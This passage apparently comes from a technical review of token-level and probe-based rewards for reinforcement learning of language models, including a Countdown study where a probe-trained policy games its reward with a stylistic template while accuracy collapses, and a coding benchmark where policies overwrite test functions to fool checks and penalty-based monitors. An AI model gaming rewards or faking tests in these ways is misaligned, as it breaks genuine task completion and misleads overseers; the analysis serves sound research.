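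When a policy gradient method sums the credits from each step onwards, potential-based shaping is the same as subtracting a separate baseline at each position, so it leaves the average update unchanged. In the example, these sums are −0.5, −0.8 and −0.3, each of which is the final reward of 0 minus the estimate before that step. A method that gives each step only its own credit would instead reinforce the first step (+0.3) and penalise the other two. This assigns credit more precisely, but the update is then only as good as the estimates.

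Unlike potential-based shaping, a fixed bonus can change which answer earns the most reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and each firing of a feature adds 0.1, a wrong answer with fourteen firings earns 1.4 and a correct one with three earns 1.3, so training favours the wrong answer. In an experiment from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in a loop that collected the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

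### SAE features as a reward for every token

Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* (2026), a page that a developer published on the model-sharing site, gives the most direct test of SAE features as a token-level reward. The results are self-published and have had no peer review. The developer trained an SAE with 40,960 features, 128 of them active at a time, on layer 18 of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The next step was to compare feature activations on correct and wrong answers in a sample of 50 answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The ten features most typical of correct answers became the "helpful" set and the ten most typical of wrong answers the "harmful" set. The score is the difference between their total activations:

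$$f = \sum_{i \in \text{helpful}} z_i - \sum_{j \in \text{harmful}} z_j$$

On 100 other questions, the rank correlation between this score and correctness was 0.54. Another test forced five helpful and five harmful features, chosen by a slightly different rule, up or down while the model wrote. On 50 questions, this fixed three or four of the model's six failures but spoiled more correct answers than it fixed, and accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points. The developer hoped a reward would let the policy learn when to use the features.

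All four GRPO runs started from 64% accuracy:

| Reward | Training questions | Learning rate | Test questions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 500 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 74% |
| Outcome + SAE features, per answer | 500 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 76% |
| Outcome + raw direction, per answer | 500 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 65% |
| Outcome + SAE features, per token | 7,500 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, then 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 | 83% |

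The first two runs are a fair comparison because they used the same seed and settings, but they provide no real evidence that the features helped. Their scores differ by only two questions out of 100, and the outcome-only run had reached 76% at step 80 before its score fell.

The gap between the SAE features and the raw direction is larger. The developer thinks this is because splitting the hidden state into sparse features removes irrelevant content, such as length and style, that would otherwise corrupt the reward. However, the raw direction came from layer 13 and its score was a cosine similarity, so the two rewards differed in more than sparsity. Each reward was also tested in only one run.

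The 83% figure is harder to interpret because the per-token run had fifteen times as many training questions as the answer-level runs, four questions per update instead of one, and eventually three times the learning rate. The published comparison has no outcome-only run at the higher rate, and the per-token result comes from one seed. The 7-point gap between 83% and 76% has a sampling error of about 4.6 points, because the 76% was measured on only 100 questions.

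The timing of the gain also suggests that the learning rate caused it. The per-token run began with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and at step 200 its accuracy was still 64%. The developer raised the rate at step 232, and accuracy reached 83% by step 400. At the lower rate, the outcome-only run had gained 10 points in 100 steps. This comparison gives no sign that token-level scores speed up learning, but it doesn't show that they slow it down either, because the two runs had different batch settings.

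The Hugging Face page presents the rise in the feature score, from −0.02 to a peak of 0.58 after the learning rate changed, as evidence that the features drove the improvement. But the developer had picked these features because they accompany correct answers, so their score would probably rise in any run that produced more correct answers.

The 64% starting score also understates the model's ability because it comes from a bare question-and-answer prompt. With the chat format the model expects, the untrained model got 88% on 50 questions, more than the trained model's 83%. Part of the 19-point gain may therefore come from practice with an unfamiliar format. Some Qwen models have also improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. The developer also tested for reward hacking with 50 prompts designed to provoke it. The number of answers that showed it rose from two to four, which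 is too few to establish a change.

### Implicit process rewards

The twenty features in that experiment stayed fixed while the policy changed. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), instead keeps retraining its token-level scorer $\pi_\phi$ on the policy's latest answers. The scorer is a second language model, and PRIME computes the scores from its output probabilities rather than from hidden states.

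The underlying idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer rates a whole answer by how much more probable it finds the answer than a fixed reference model does:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Training adjusts the scorer until the sigmoid of $r_\phi(y)$ predicts whether the answer is correct, which requires only the verifier's judgment of the finished answer. The score is a sum of one term per token, and PRIME uses each term as that token's reward. Cui and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a token with probability 0.6 under the scorer and 0.3 under the reference model gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 gets about −0.069. The 2024 study found that training the scorer on labels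 for individual steps did not further improve its ability to pick the best of several answers.

At the start of a PRIME run, the policy, the scorer and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is zero. In each round, the policy samples four answers per problem, the verifier grades them, and the scorer trains on the grades. With the discount left out, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{s \ge t}\big[r_\phi(y_{i,s}) - c_i\big] + R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

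where $c_i$ is the average token reward in the other answers. The last two terms are the ordinary RLOO advantage. Unlike an ordinary baseline, $c_i$ comes off once for every remaining token, so the length of the rest of the answer affects the advantage.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and coding. Its average score over seven benchmarks was 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 240 steps, it was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with RLOO using the outcome reward alone. Each step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 with RLOO, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. PRIME also led by about 4 points in a comparison with 800 steps and in another with sixteen answers per problem. The 15.1-point gain in the abstract is the difference between the starting model and a PRIME model after 592 steps, so it includes any gain the outcome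 reward alone would have produced.

Updating the scorer seems essential. Cui and colleagues also trained a scorer in advance on 500,000 additional samples and then froze it. At first it was highly accurate at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, whereas scorers that kept learning became more accurate. Fixed sets of SAE features could lose accuracy in the same way.

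Whether PRIME works because it divides credit among tokens is less clear. Its token rewards are potential differences, with the running total of the score, $v_\phi$, as the potential. But that potential isn't zero at the end, so the finished answer keeps $r_\phi(y)$. In effect, PRIME adds a learned score for the whole answer to the verifier's score. In a separate experiment with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, Cui and colleagues tried the running total both as a baseline and as a source of rewards:

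$$A_t^{\text{baseline}} = R - v_\phi(y_{<t}), \qquad A_t^{\text{reward}} = R + r_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

The reward version did much better, and Cui and colleagues conclude that process rewards are more useful than value models. But the two formulas differ only in $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token in an answer, so the improvement must come from this answer-level score. It may help because plain REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 never penalises a wrong answer, while $r_\phi(y)$ is negative for answers that the scorer rates as probably wrong. RLOO already penalises wrong answers, so that difference doesn't explain PRIME's lead in the main comparison. A run that added $r_\phi(y)$ once per answer would show how much of that lead comes from scoring tokens separately.

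*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same log-ratio to agents, which act over several turns, and scores each action as a unit. Its scorer learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, so training it requires only a ranking of the two attempts. The paper describes PRIME as usable only with binary outcomes, although Cui and colleagues rewarded code by the fraction of tests passed.

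### Distance from a learned flow

A token-level signal can also come from hidden states without named features. *RLFR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; a different group from SARM's) rewards hidden states that resemble those in good solutions. In the paper's sample of 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to a mathematics problem, hidden states differed visibly between correct and wrong solutions late in the answer, but not early on. Some hidden states in wrong answers also looked like those in correct ones, and Zhang and colleagues argue that an outcome reward penalises these unfairly.

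To measure resemblance, they use flow matching, a technique from image generation. A small network learns to turn random noise into examples of a chosen kind of data, in this case hidden states from good solutions. Training takes a noise vector $\epsilon$ and a real hidden state $x$, and mixes them in proportion $t$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x$$

The network $v_\phi$ sees the mixture and predicts the direction from the noise to the hidden state, $x - \epsilon$. It learns to do this well for hidden states like those in its training data. For other hidden states the error should be larger, so the error can measure how unusual a hidden state is:

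$$D(x) = \| v_\phi(x_t, t) - (x - \epsilon) \|^2$$

RLFR computes $D$ for each token at $t = 0.8$, where the mixture is mostly signal, using layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. The network also gets the next token's hidden state as context. RLFR then rescales the errors within each answer to run from −1 to 1, sets values between −0.6 and 0.6 to zero as noise, and multiplies the rest by −0.01. If three tokens have errors of 2, 5 and 10, the rescaled values are −1, −0.25 and 1, and the rewards are +0.01, 0 and −0.01. A token's advantage is the usual GRPO advantage plus the sum of these rewards from that token onwards.

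Even rewards of 0.01 per token can add up, because they are summed without a discount or a baseline. If an answer has 100 more tokens at the full reward than at the full penalty, its first token gets an extra +1. GRPO gives a correct answer the same amount when half the group is right. The rewards are also not potential differences, so shaping theory doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

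On five mathematics benchmarks, RLFR raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 42.8% with outcome-only GRPO to 44.3%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.8% to 11.1%. Llama gained more, but from a very low baseline. Two of the five benchmarks are recent editions of the AIME competition, with 30 problems each. The main scores use one answer per problem, so each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and RLFR's lead on AIME 2024 with the Qwen model is a single problem. On image-and-text reasoning, two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained an average of 1.6 and 2.0 points, respectively.

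The reference data has to keep up with the policy here too. Zhang and colleagues first train the flow network on hidden states from curated solutions, then update it during the run with the policy's own correct answers. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the full RLFR method averaged 49.2% on mathematics, compared with 46.8% for outcome-only GRPO. Freezing the flow network after its initial training reduced RLFR's average to 46.8%, the same as GRPO. Skipping the initial training reduced it to 45.6%, below GRPO.

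The signal often gave positive rewards to mathematical tokens such as "sqrt", "frac" and "times", and negative rewards to words that set up or connect the reasoning, such as "To", "determine" and "understand". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy has many possible continuations before a connecting word, which makes the hidden state ambiguous and hard for the flow network to predict.

### Updating only at high-entropy tokens

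Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, give those same connecting words most of the credit. They leave the reward as it is and choose which tokens it updates, using the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ in the vocabulary at position $t$. The entropy is 0 if the policy gives one token all the probability, and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two. Of over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, half had an entropy below 0.01 and a fifth were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" had some of the highest averages, while word endings and pieces of formulas had some of the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because the reasoning can branch there.

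During training, they keep the update for the top 20% of tokens in each batch and drop it for the rest:

$$A'_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } H_{i,t} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that selects the top 20% of tokens. The reward is still the verifier's 0 or 1, and the remaining tokens all share the same advantage. The credit is therefore sparse, but it doesn't depend on which tokens were right. In a wrong answer, every fork gets the same penalty, even where the policy chose well.

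The comparison uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with all tokens and with the top 20%. Accuracy is averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with sixteen answers per question.

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Tokens per answer, all | Tokens per answer, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

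The gain grows with model size, though three models from one family are weak evidence of a trend. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the method also did better on a coding benchmark, although training used mathematics problems. Answers became longer in every case, by 61% for the middle-sized model, so some of the improvement may come from more reasoning per question. Llama 3.1 8B first needed supervised training on solutions from a larger model. The method still did better there, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues find the result less convincing.

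When the policy is almost certain of a token, the gradient of its log-probability is usually close to zero, so the token contributes little to the update. This helps explain why dropping 80% of the tokens does no harm, but not why it improves the larger models. Wang and colleagues propose that updates at low-entropy tokens reduce exploration. Consistent with this, overall entropy during training was highest when they kept 20% of tokens, and lower at 10%, 50% and 100%. Training only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, which they tried on the smallest model, lowered both entropy and accuracy.

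RLFR discourages many of the words at which Wang and colleagues concentrate their updates, but the two results are compatible. The entropy rule strengthens a "however" in correct answers and weakens it in wrong ones, so it doesn't favour the word itself. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that rewards high entropy directly. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 38.6%, about 4 points below the outcome reward alone. The developer of the Qwen3.5-4B SAE also saw accuracy fall, by 8 points on 50 questions, after amplifying five features that fire near words such as "however", "wait" and "let me". These features ranked highest as signs of reasoning but barely differed between correct and wrong answers.

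## What happens when a correctness probe is the only reward

Prasad and colleagues, who used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting its own false claims, relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the probe labels and the final evaluation. That evaluation would probably have missed a policy that exploited Gemini's mistakes. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a policy on a probe's score using tasks where a program can check every answer. Their report is a student project for a Stanford course and has not been peer reviewed. They trained only one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the probe's score.

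The task is Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Each problem gives three or four integers and a target, and the model has to write an equation that uses every number exactly once and equals the target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. The verifier returns 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for an incorrect equation it can parse, and 0 for anything else.

### A probe that picks good answers

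Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a model that another developer had fine-tuned on worked Countdown solutions. They trained it for 100 steps of RLOO with the verifier's score as the reward, which raised the accuracy of its first answer from 29% to 55%. They then fitted a linear probe to the layer 16 hidden state at the token that closes the model's reasoning, to predict whether the equation that follows will be correct.

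On 406 problems outside the training pool, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. Probes at random positions in the reasoning reached only 0.56, so the information about correctness is concentrated near the end. By that point the model has often written out several candidate equations, and the probe may partly be detecting whether the last one hit the target. Before any reinforcement learning, a probe at the same position in the fine-tuned model reached 0.90.

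The probe was useful for choosing among finished rollouts. Using it to pick the highest-scoring of 16 rollouts per problem raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling until a rollout scored at least 0.95, with a limit of 16, gave 67.5% accuracy and needed 6.3 rollouts on average. When the system answered only the half of cases where the probe was most confident, 98% of its answers were right. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's AUROC was 0.974, and best-of-16 selection raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

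Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. In 97 rollouts, they added the direction to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy was between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than with a random direction of the same size, which is within sampling error. The probe could therefore predict correctness along a direction that had no detectable effect on the answer.

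### The same probe as a reward

In the next experiment, the reward was the probe's estimated probability that an answer was correct, instead of the verifier's score. The verifier still scored the rollouts, but its scores were only logged. One 100-step run started from the verifier-trained policy, whose activations the probe had been trained on, and another started from the fine-tuned model.

| Step | Probe (start: verifier-trained) | Verifier (start: verifier-trained) | Probe (start: fine-tuned) | Verifier (start: fine-tuned) |
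|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

When training started from the verifier-trained policy, the probe's score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the verifier's fell from 0.57 to 0.32, although little seemed wrong for the first 30 steps. When it started from the fine-tuned model, the two scores diverged within 20 steps. The rewards are easiest to compare from this second starting point, because 100 steps of training on the verifier's score had raised the same model's first-answer accuracy by 26 points, while 100 steps on the probe's score lowered it by 22.

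The report's headline losses, 25 points for the first run and 22 for the second, come from different measurements. The 25-point loss comes from the training log, while the 22-point loss is the fall in first-answer accuracy, from 29.0% to 7.3%, in a separate evaluation on held-out problems. In that evaluation, the first run lost 31 points, from 55.0% to 23.6%.

Partial credit probably explains part of the gap between 25 and 31 points. Yeung and Ramaswamy call the logged value accuracy, but it looks like the verifier's average score, in which a wrong equation earns 0.1. A policy that is right 7.3% of the time and otherwise writes parseable wrong equations would average 0.073 + 0.1 × 0.927 = 0.166, which matches the second run's last logged value. With the same correction, the first run's 0.572 and 0.321 become accuracies of about 52% and 25%, a loss of 28 points. Differences between the training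 and held-out problems could account for the other three points.

A probe can work well for selecting rollouts and still be a bad reward, because the two uses apply it to different text. In selection, the rollouts come from a policy that isn't trained to raise the probe's score, so wrong answers with high scores stay rare. Training on the score makes them more common. Suppose the probe scores four rollouts 0.99, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the middle two are correct. The RLOO advantages are about +0.46, +0.07, −0.06 and −0.46. The largest positive update goes to a wrong answer, and one of the correct answers becomes less likely.

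The probe's position makes this worse. It reads the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, before the model writes its equation. That state depends only on the text so far, so two rollouts with identical reasoning and different equations get the same reward. The policy could write persuasive reasoning followed by any equation without losing reward.

### The style without the arithmetic

Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that the probe had learned a style that tended to accompany correct answers. They scored each rollout's reasoning from 0 to 7 by counting how many of seven stylistic markers appeared in it, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps, and verification words such as "perfect". The table compares 8,000 rollouts from the verifier-trained policy with 8,000 from the probe-trained policy that started from the fine-tuned model.

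| | Verifier-trained | Probe-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of markers | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Rollouts with three or more markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong rollouts with three or more markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

In one rollout, the probe-trained policy had to reach 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 4 × 21 = 84. A correct solution is 89 − 58 − (68 − 62) = 31 − 6 = 25. For the earlier problem with a target of 62, the same policy began "Let me analyze this step by step" and then gave (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

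The counts show that the policy adopted the template while its arithmetic collapsed. They are weaker evidence that the template raised the probe's score. A correlation of 0.32 is too low to explain an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe must originally have used much more than these markers. The table also implies that only about 17% of the verifier-trained policy's correct rollouts had three or more markers, compared with 12.5% of its wrong ones. A direct test would add the markers to a fixed piece of reasoning and measure the change in the probe's score, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report one.

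A probe could plausibly pick up style from this kind of data. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that the fine-tuning examples paired correct equations with structured reasoning, so the probe had no examples of one without the other. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked SAE features during training and found that the features that grew along with the reward fired mostly on paragraph breaks, Markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. Any feature that grows steadily during a successful run will correlate with reward, so this doesn't show that formatting helped the model solve problems. Still, the finding shows that a probe trained on the results has plenty of formatting to learn from. Training the probe on solutions rewritten in a neutral style might help, but Yeung and Ramaswamy did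 not try it.

The explanation for the other run is less convincing. That policy learned to write several answers in a row, which the report describes as another way of exploiting the probe. But the probe reads the text before the first answer, so extra answers could not have raised the reward. They may be a side effect of training or evaluation, since Yeung and Ramaswamy trace multiple answers to a mismatch in the token that ends a rollout.

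They also claim that training turned the probe's direction into one that controls the model's accuracy. When they repeated the steering test on this policy, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random one. But with about 100 rollouts, this 8-point gap has a sampling error of nearly 6 points, so the claim needs a larger test. Accuracy without steering was 23.7%, which means most of the gap comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. When they doubled the steering strength, accuracy was lower with the probe's direction than with the random one.

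### Keeping the verifier in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested two ways of giving the probe a smaller role. Both runs started from the fine-tuned model and lasted 100 steps. One multiplies the verifier's score $v$ by the probe's score $q$:

$$r = v \cdot q$$

A wrong answer now earns at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 earns 0.099, and a correct one with a score of 0.6 earns 0.6. The ranking can still be wrong if the probe gives a correct answer a very low score. A correct answer with a score of 0.05 would earn less than the wrong answer with a score of 0.99.

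Training did not collapse. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the policy trained on the verifier alone. The 2.8-point gain was not significant in an analysis with one rollout per problem (p ≈ 0.18). Pooling all 8,000 rollouts made it look significant, but the 16 rollouts for each problem are not independent. Each method also had only one training run.

How well the cap works depends on the algorithm. Suppose all four rollouts for a problem are wrong but parseable, with probe scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The rewards are 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, and the RLOO advantages are between −0.04 and +0.04. GRPO would scale these up to about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the policy would get a full-sized update towards responses the probe scores highly. Giving wrong answers a verifier score of 0 prevents this by making all four rewards 0.

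*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, includes a similar rule. It describes an agent trained on the sum of separate rewards for correctness and good behaviour. By step 1,302, the agent's total reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The guide recommends giving the behavioural rewards only when the answer is correct, since changing their weights still lets the agent get them without solving the problem.

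The other method uses the probe to choose which rollouts the policy learns from, while the verifier still supplies the reward. The policy writes eight rollouts per problem. The four with the highest probe scores stay in the update, and the other four get an advantage of zero. A wrong answer with a high probe score therefore stays in the update and gets a negative advantage from the verifier, whereas using the probe as the reward would reinforce it. However, the policy learns nothing from correct answers with low probe scores.

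First-answer accuracy with this method was 59.8%, a 1.5-point gain that was also not significant. The average number of answers per rollout fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy present as the policy learning to commit early and get the answer right. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of rollouts had no counted answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy also say elsewhere that their training sampler stopped every rollout after the first answer. If this run used the same sampler, the probe never scored a rollout with several answers, so its reward could not have favored giving one answer over giving several.

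A third proposal keeps the verifier's score as the reward and uses the probe only as the baseline. As with any valid baseline, inflating it does not increase the policy's reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but did not run the comparison, although their summary table lists the method as stable. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) does train with value estimates from the policy's hidden states.

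Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less it contributes to the gradient. A simpler explanation fits their results equally well, which is that stability depends on keeping the verifier in the reward, since runs stayed stable with it and collapsed without it. Their advice for tasks without a verifier is also limited, because all three alternatives to a probe reward need one.

### Why probe rewards may have worked better against hallucinations

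Prasad and colleagues also trained a policy on probe scores, which rewarded it for correcting or retracting false claims in its own answers. They reported fewer such claims, or hallucinations, and no collapse. Their experiment differs from the Countdown one in many ways.

| | Countdown | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
| Labels for the reward probe | Exact verifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
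| Text the probe reads | Reasoning, up to its last token | The whole correction or retraction |
| Other factors in the reward | None | Ratings for legibility and staying on topic |
| Model whose activations the probe reads | A copy reloaded from the latest checkpoint | The original model, fixed |
| Training steps | 100 | 360 |

One possible cause is that the model the probe reads kept changing. Yeung and Ramaswamy call this model frozen, but they replaced it with the latest policy in each round, so its activations could drift away from those the probe had learned from. A fixed model avoids this drift, but experiments with other internal signals have had mixed results from freezing. In one study covered by the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a policy trained on a model's certainty about its own answers exploited a frozen scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy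 went 150 steps without being exploited. In longer runs in other studies, the certainty reward collapsed too.

The extra ratings may have helped, but it isn't clear that they would have caught the Countdown template, which is legible and on topic. Label quality doesn't easily explain the difference, because the Countdown labels were exact. The intended behaviour may have been easier for the larger model to learn. Prasad and colleagues suggest that learning it was easier for their policy than evading the probe, though they add that further training might change that. It probably also matters that their probe read the text it was rewarding. These explanations are all conjectures, because no experiment has varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups.

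### Over-optimisation in other reward models

Reward models trained on preferences fail in a similar way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far they could optimise a policy against an imperfect reward before the policy's real quality fell. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the large model, calling its score the gold reward.

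The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain reverses. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is about 7.4. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later.

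Choosing the best of $n$ answers also over-optimised the proxy when $n$ was large enough, with the gold reward following $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The Countdown probe's success with 16 candidates therefore doesn't guarantee success with thousands. Gao and colleagues also found similar over-optimisation in policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is some evidence against model size as the explanation for the Countdown collapse. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

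Two of the mechanisms they discuss fit the Countdown runs. First, a proxy may reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, so producing more of the feature doesn't help. Their example is answer length, which might correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Second, a proxy may fail outside its training data, for instance because longer answers were better only up to a point. The Countdown runs don't show the early rise, however. The policy that started from verifier training had already learned much of what it could from a correctness signal, and the other policy got worse almost immediately.

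Later work has extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the best possible gain grows in proportion to

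$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. They tested the dependence on data with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, 500 times as much data increases the square root of $\log M$ by only about 40%. The formula fitted well, but for the smallest proxy the data could not distinguish it from plain $\log M$. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

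The KL divergence at which quality falls varies a lot between tasks. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and the model learned to raise its score by refusing to commit to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01. The test had only 84 questions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tracked training with an exact verifier, much as the Countdown project did, and found a milder loss. After 150 steps, the flawed verifier's score was 0.94, while the true reward had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67.

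A bad reward can also improve a policy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct formatting. The model used the right format 97% of the time, and its accuracy rose about a third as much as it did with an exact verifier. So an improvement over the starting model doesn't show that a reward measures the right thing.

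It is hard to know when to stop training without an independent check. In each of four runs described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it could not be used to detect when quality began to fall. A measure based on the policy's log-probabilities peaked within 100 steps of the point where a panel of other graders rated the policy best.

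A few verified answers may be enough to prevent a collapse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a model's judgements of its own answers as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The reasoning also became formulaic, as it did in Countdown. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts stabilised training. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not try mixing a few verified problems into a probe reward.

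## Feature penalties against reward hacking

In the Countdown runs that collapsed, a probe's score was the entire reward. A probe can also have a narrower role, in which the task reward stays in place and the probe only lowers it when the policy does something forbidden. The usual target is reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through a flaw in the scoring rule without doing the task as intended. A coding model might, for instance, overwrite the tests that its program has to pass. The penalised reward is

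$$r' = r - \lambda f$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $f$ is the probe's score for the forbidden behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

### How large the penalty has to be

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong without peer review, offers realistic numbers. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems from the website LeetCode. Code that passes the tests earns a reward of 3.0, and correctly formatted code earns a further 0.5. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution. But the policy can define this function itself and overwrite the real tests, so a wrong solution with a fake test function earns 3.5, as much as a correct one.

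Suppose a monitor flags 90% of these hacks and 10% of honest answers, and each flag subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward. The average reward is then $3.5 - 0.9\lambda$ for a hack, $0.5 - 0.1\lambda$ for a wrong but honest answer, and $3.5 - 0.1\lambda$ for a correct honest answer.

| Penalty | Hack | Wrong, honest | Correct, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
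| 4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 | −14.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

A penalty of 3 is too small with a 90% accurate monitor, even though it cancels the whole reward for passing the tests. The monitor misses one hack in ten, and that hack still receives 3.5, so on a problem that the policy can't solve, hacking earns a higher average reward than an honest attempt. The benchmark used this penalty, and one run with a 90% accurate monitor failed for this reason. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of the rollouts, and their average reward had settled near the predicted 0.8. A penalty of 4 would have made hacking the worst option.

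At a penalty of 20, the average gap between correct and wrong honest answers is still 3, but the monitor's mistakes dominate individual rewards. Take a group with one correct answer, one correct answer that the monitor wrongly flags, one wrong answer and one flagged hack. With a penalty of 4, their GRPO advantages are about +1.68, −0.76, −0.15 and −0.76. With a penalty of 20, they are about +1.15, −0.99, +0.83 and −0.99. The update then reinforces the wrong answer about 70% as strongly as the unflagged correct one, and the policy learns little except to avoid being flagged.

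### A forbidden file in Countdown

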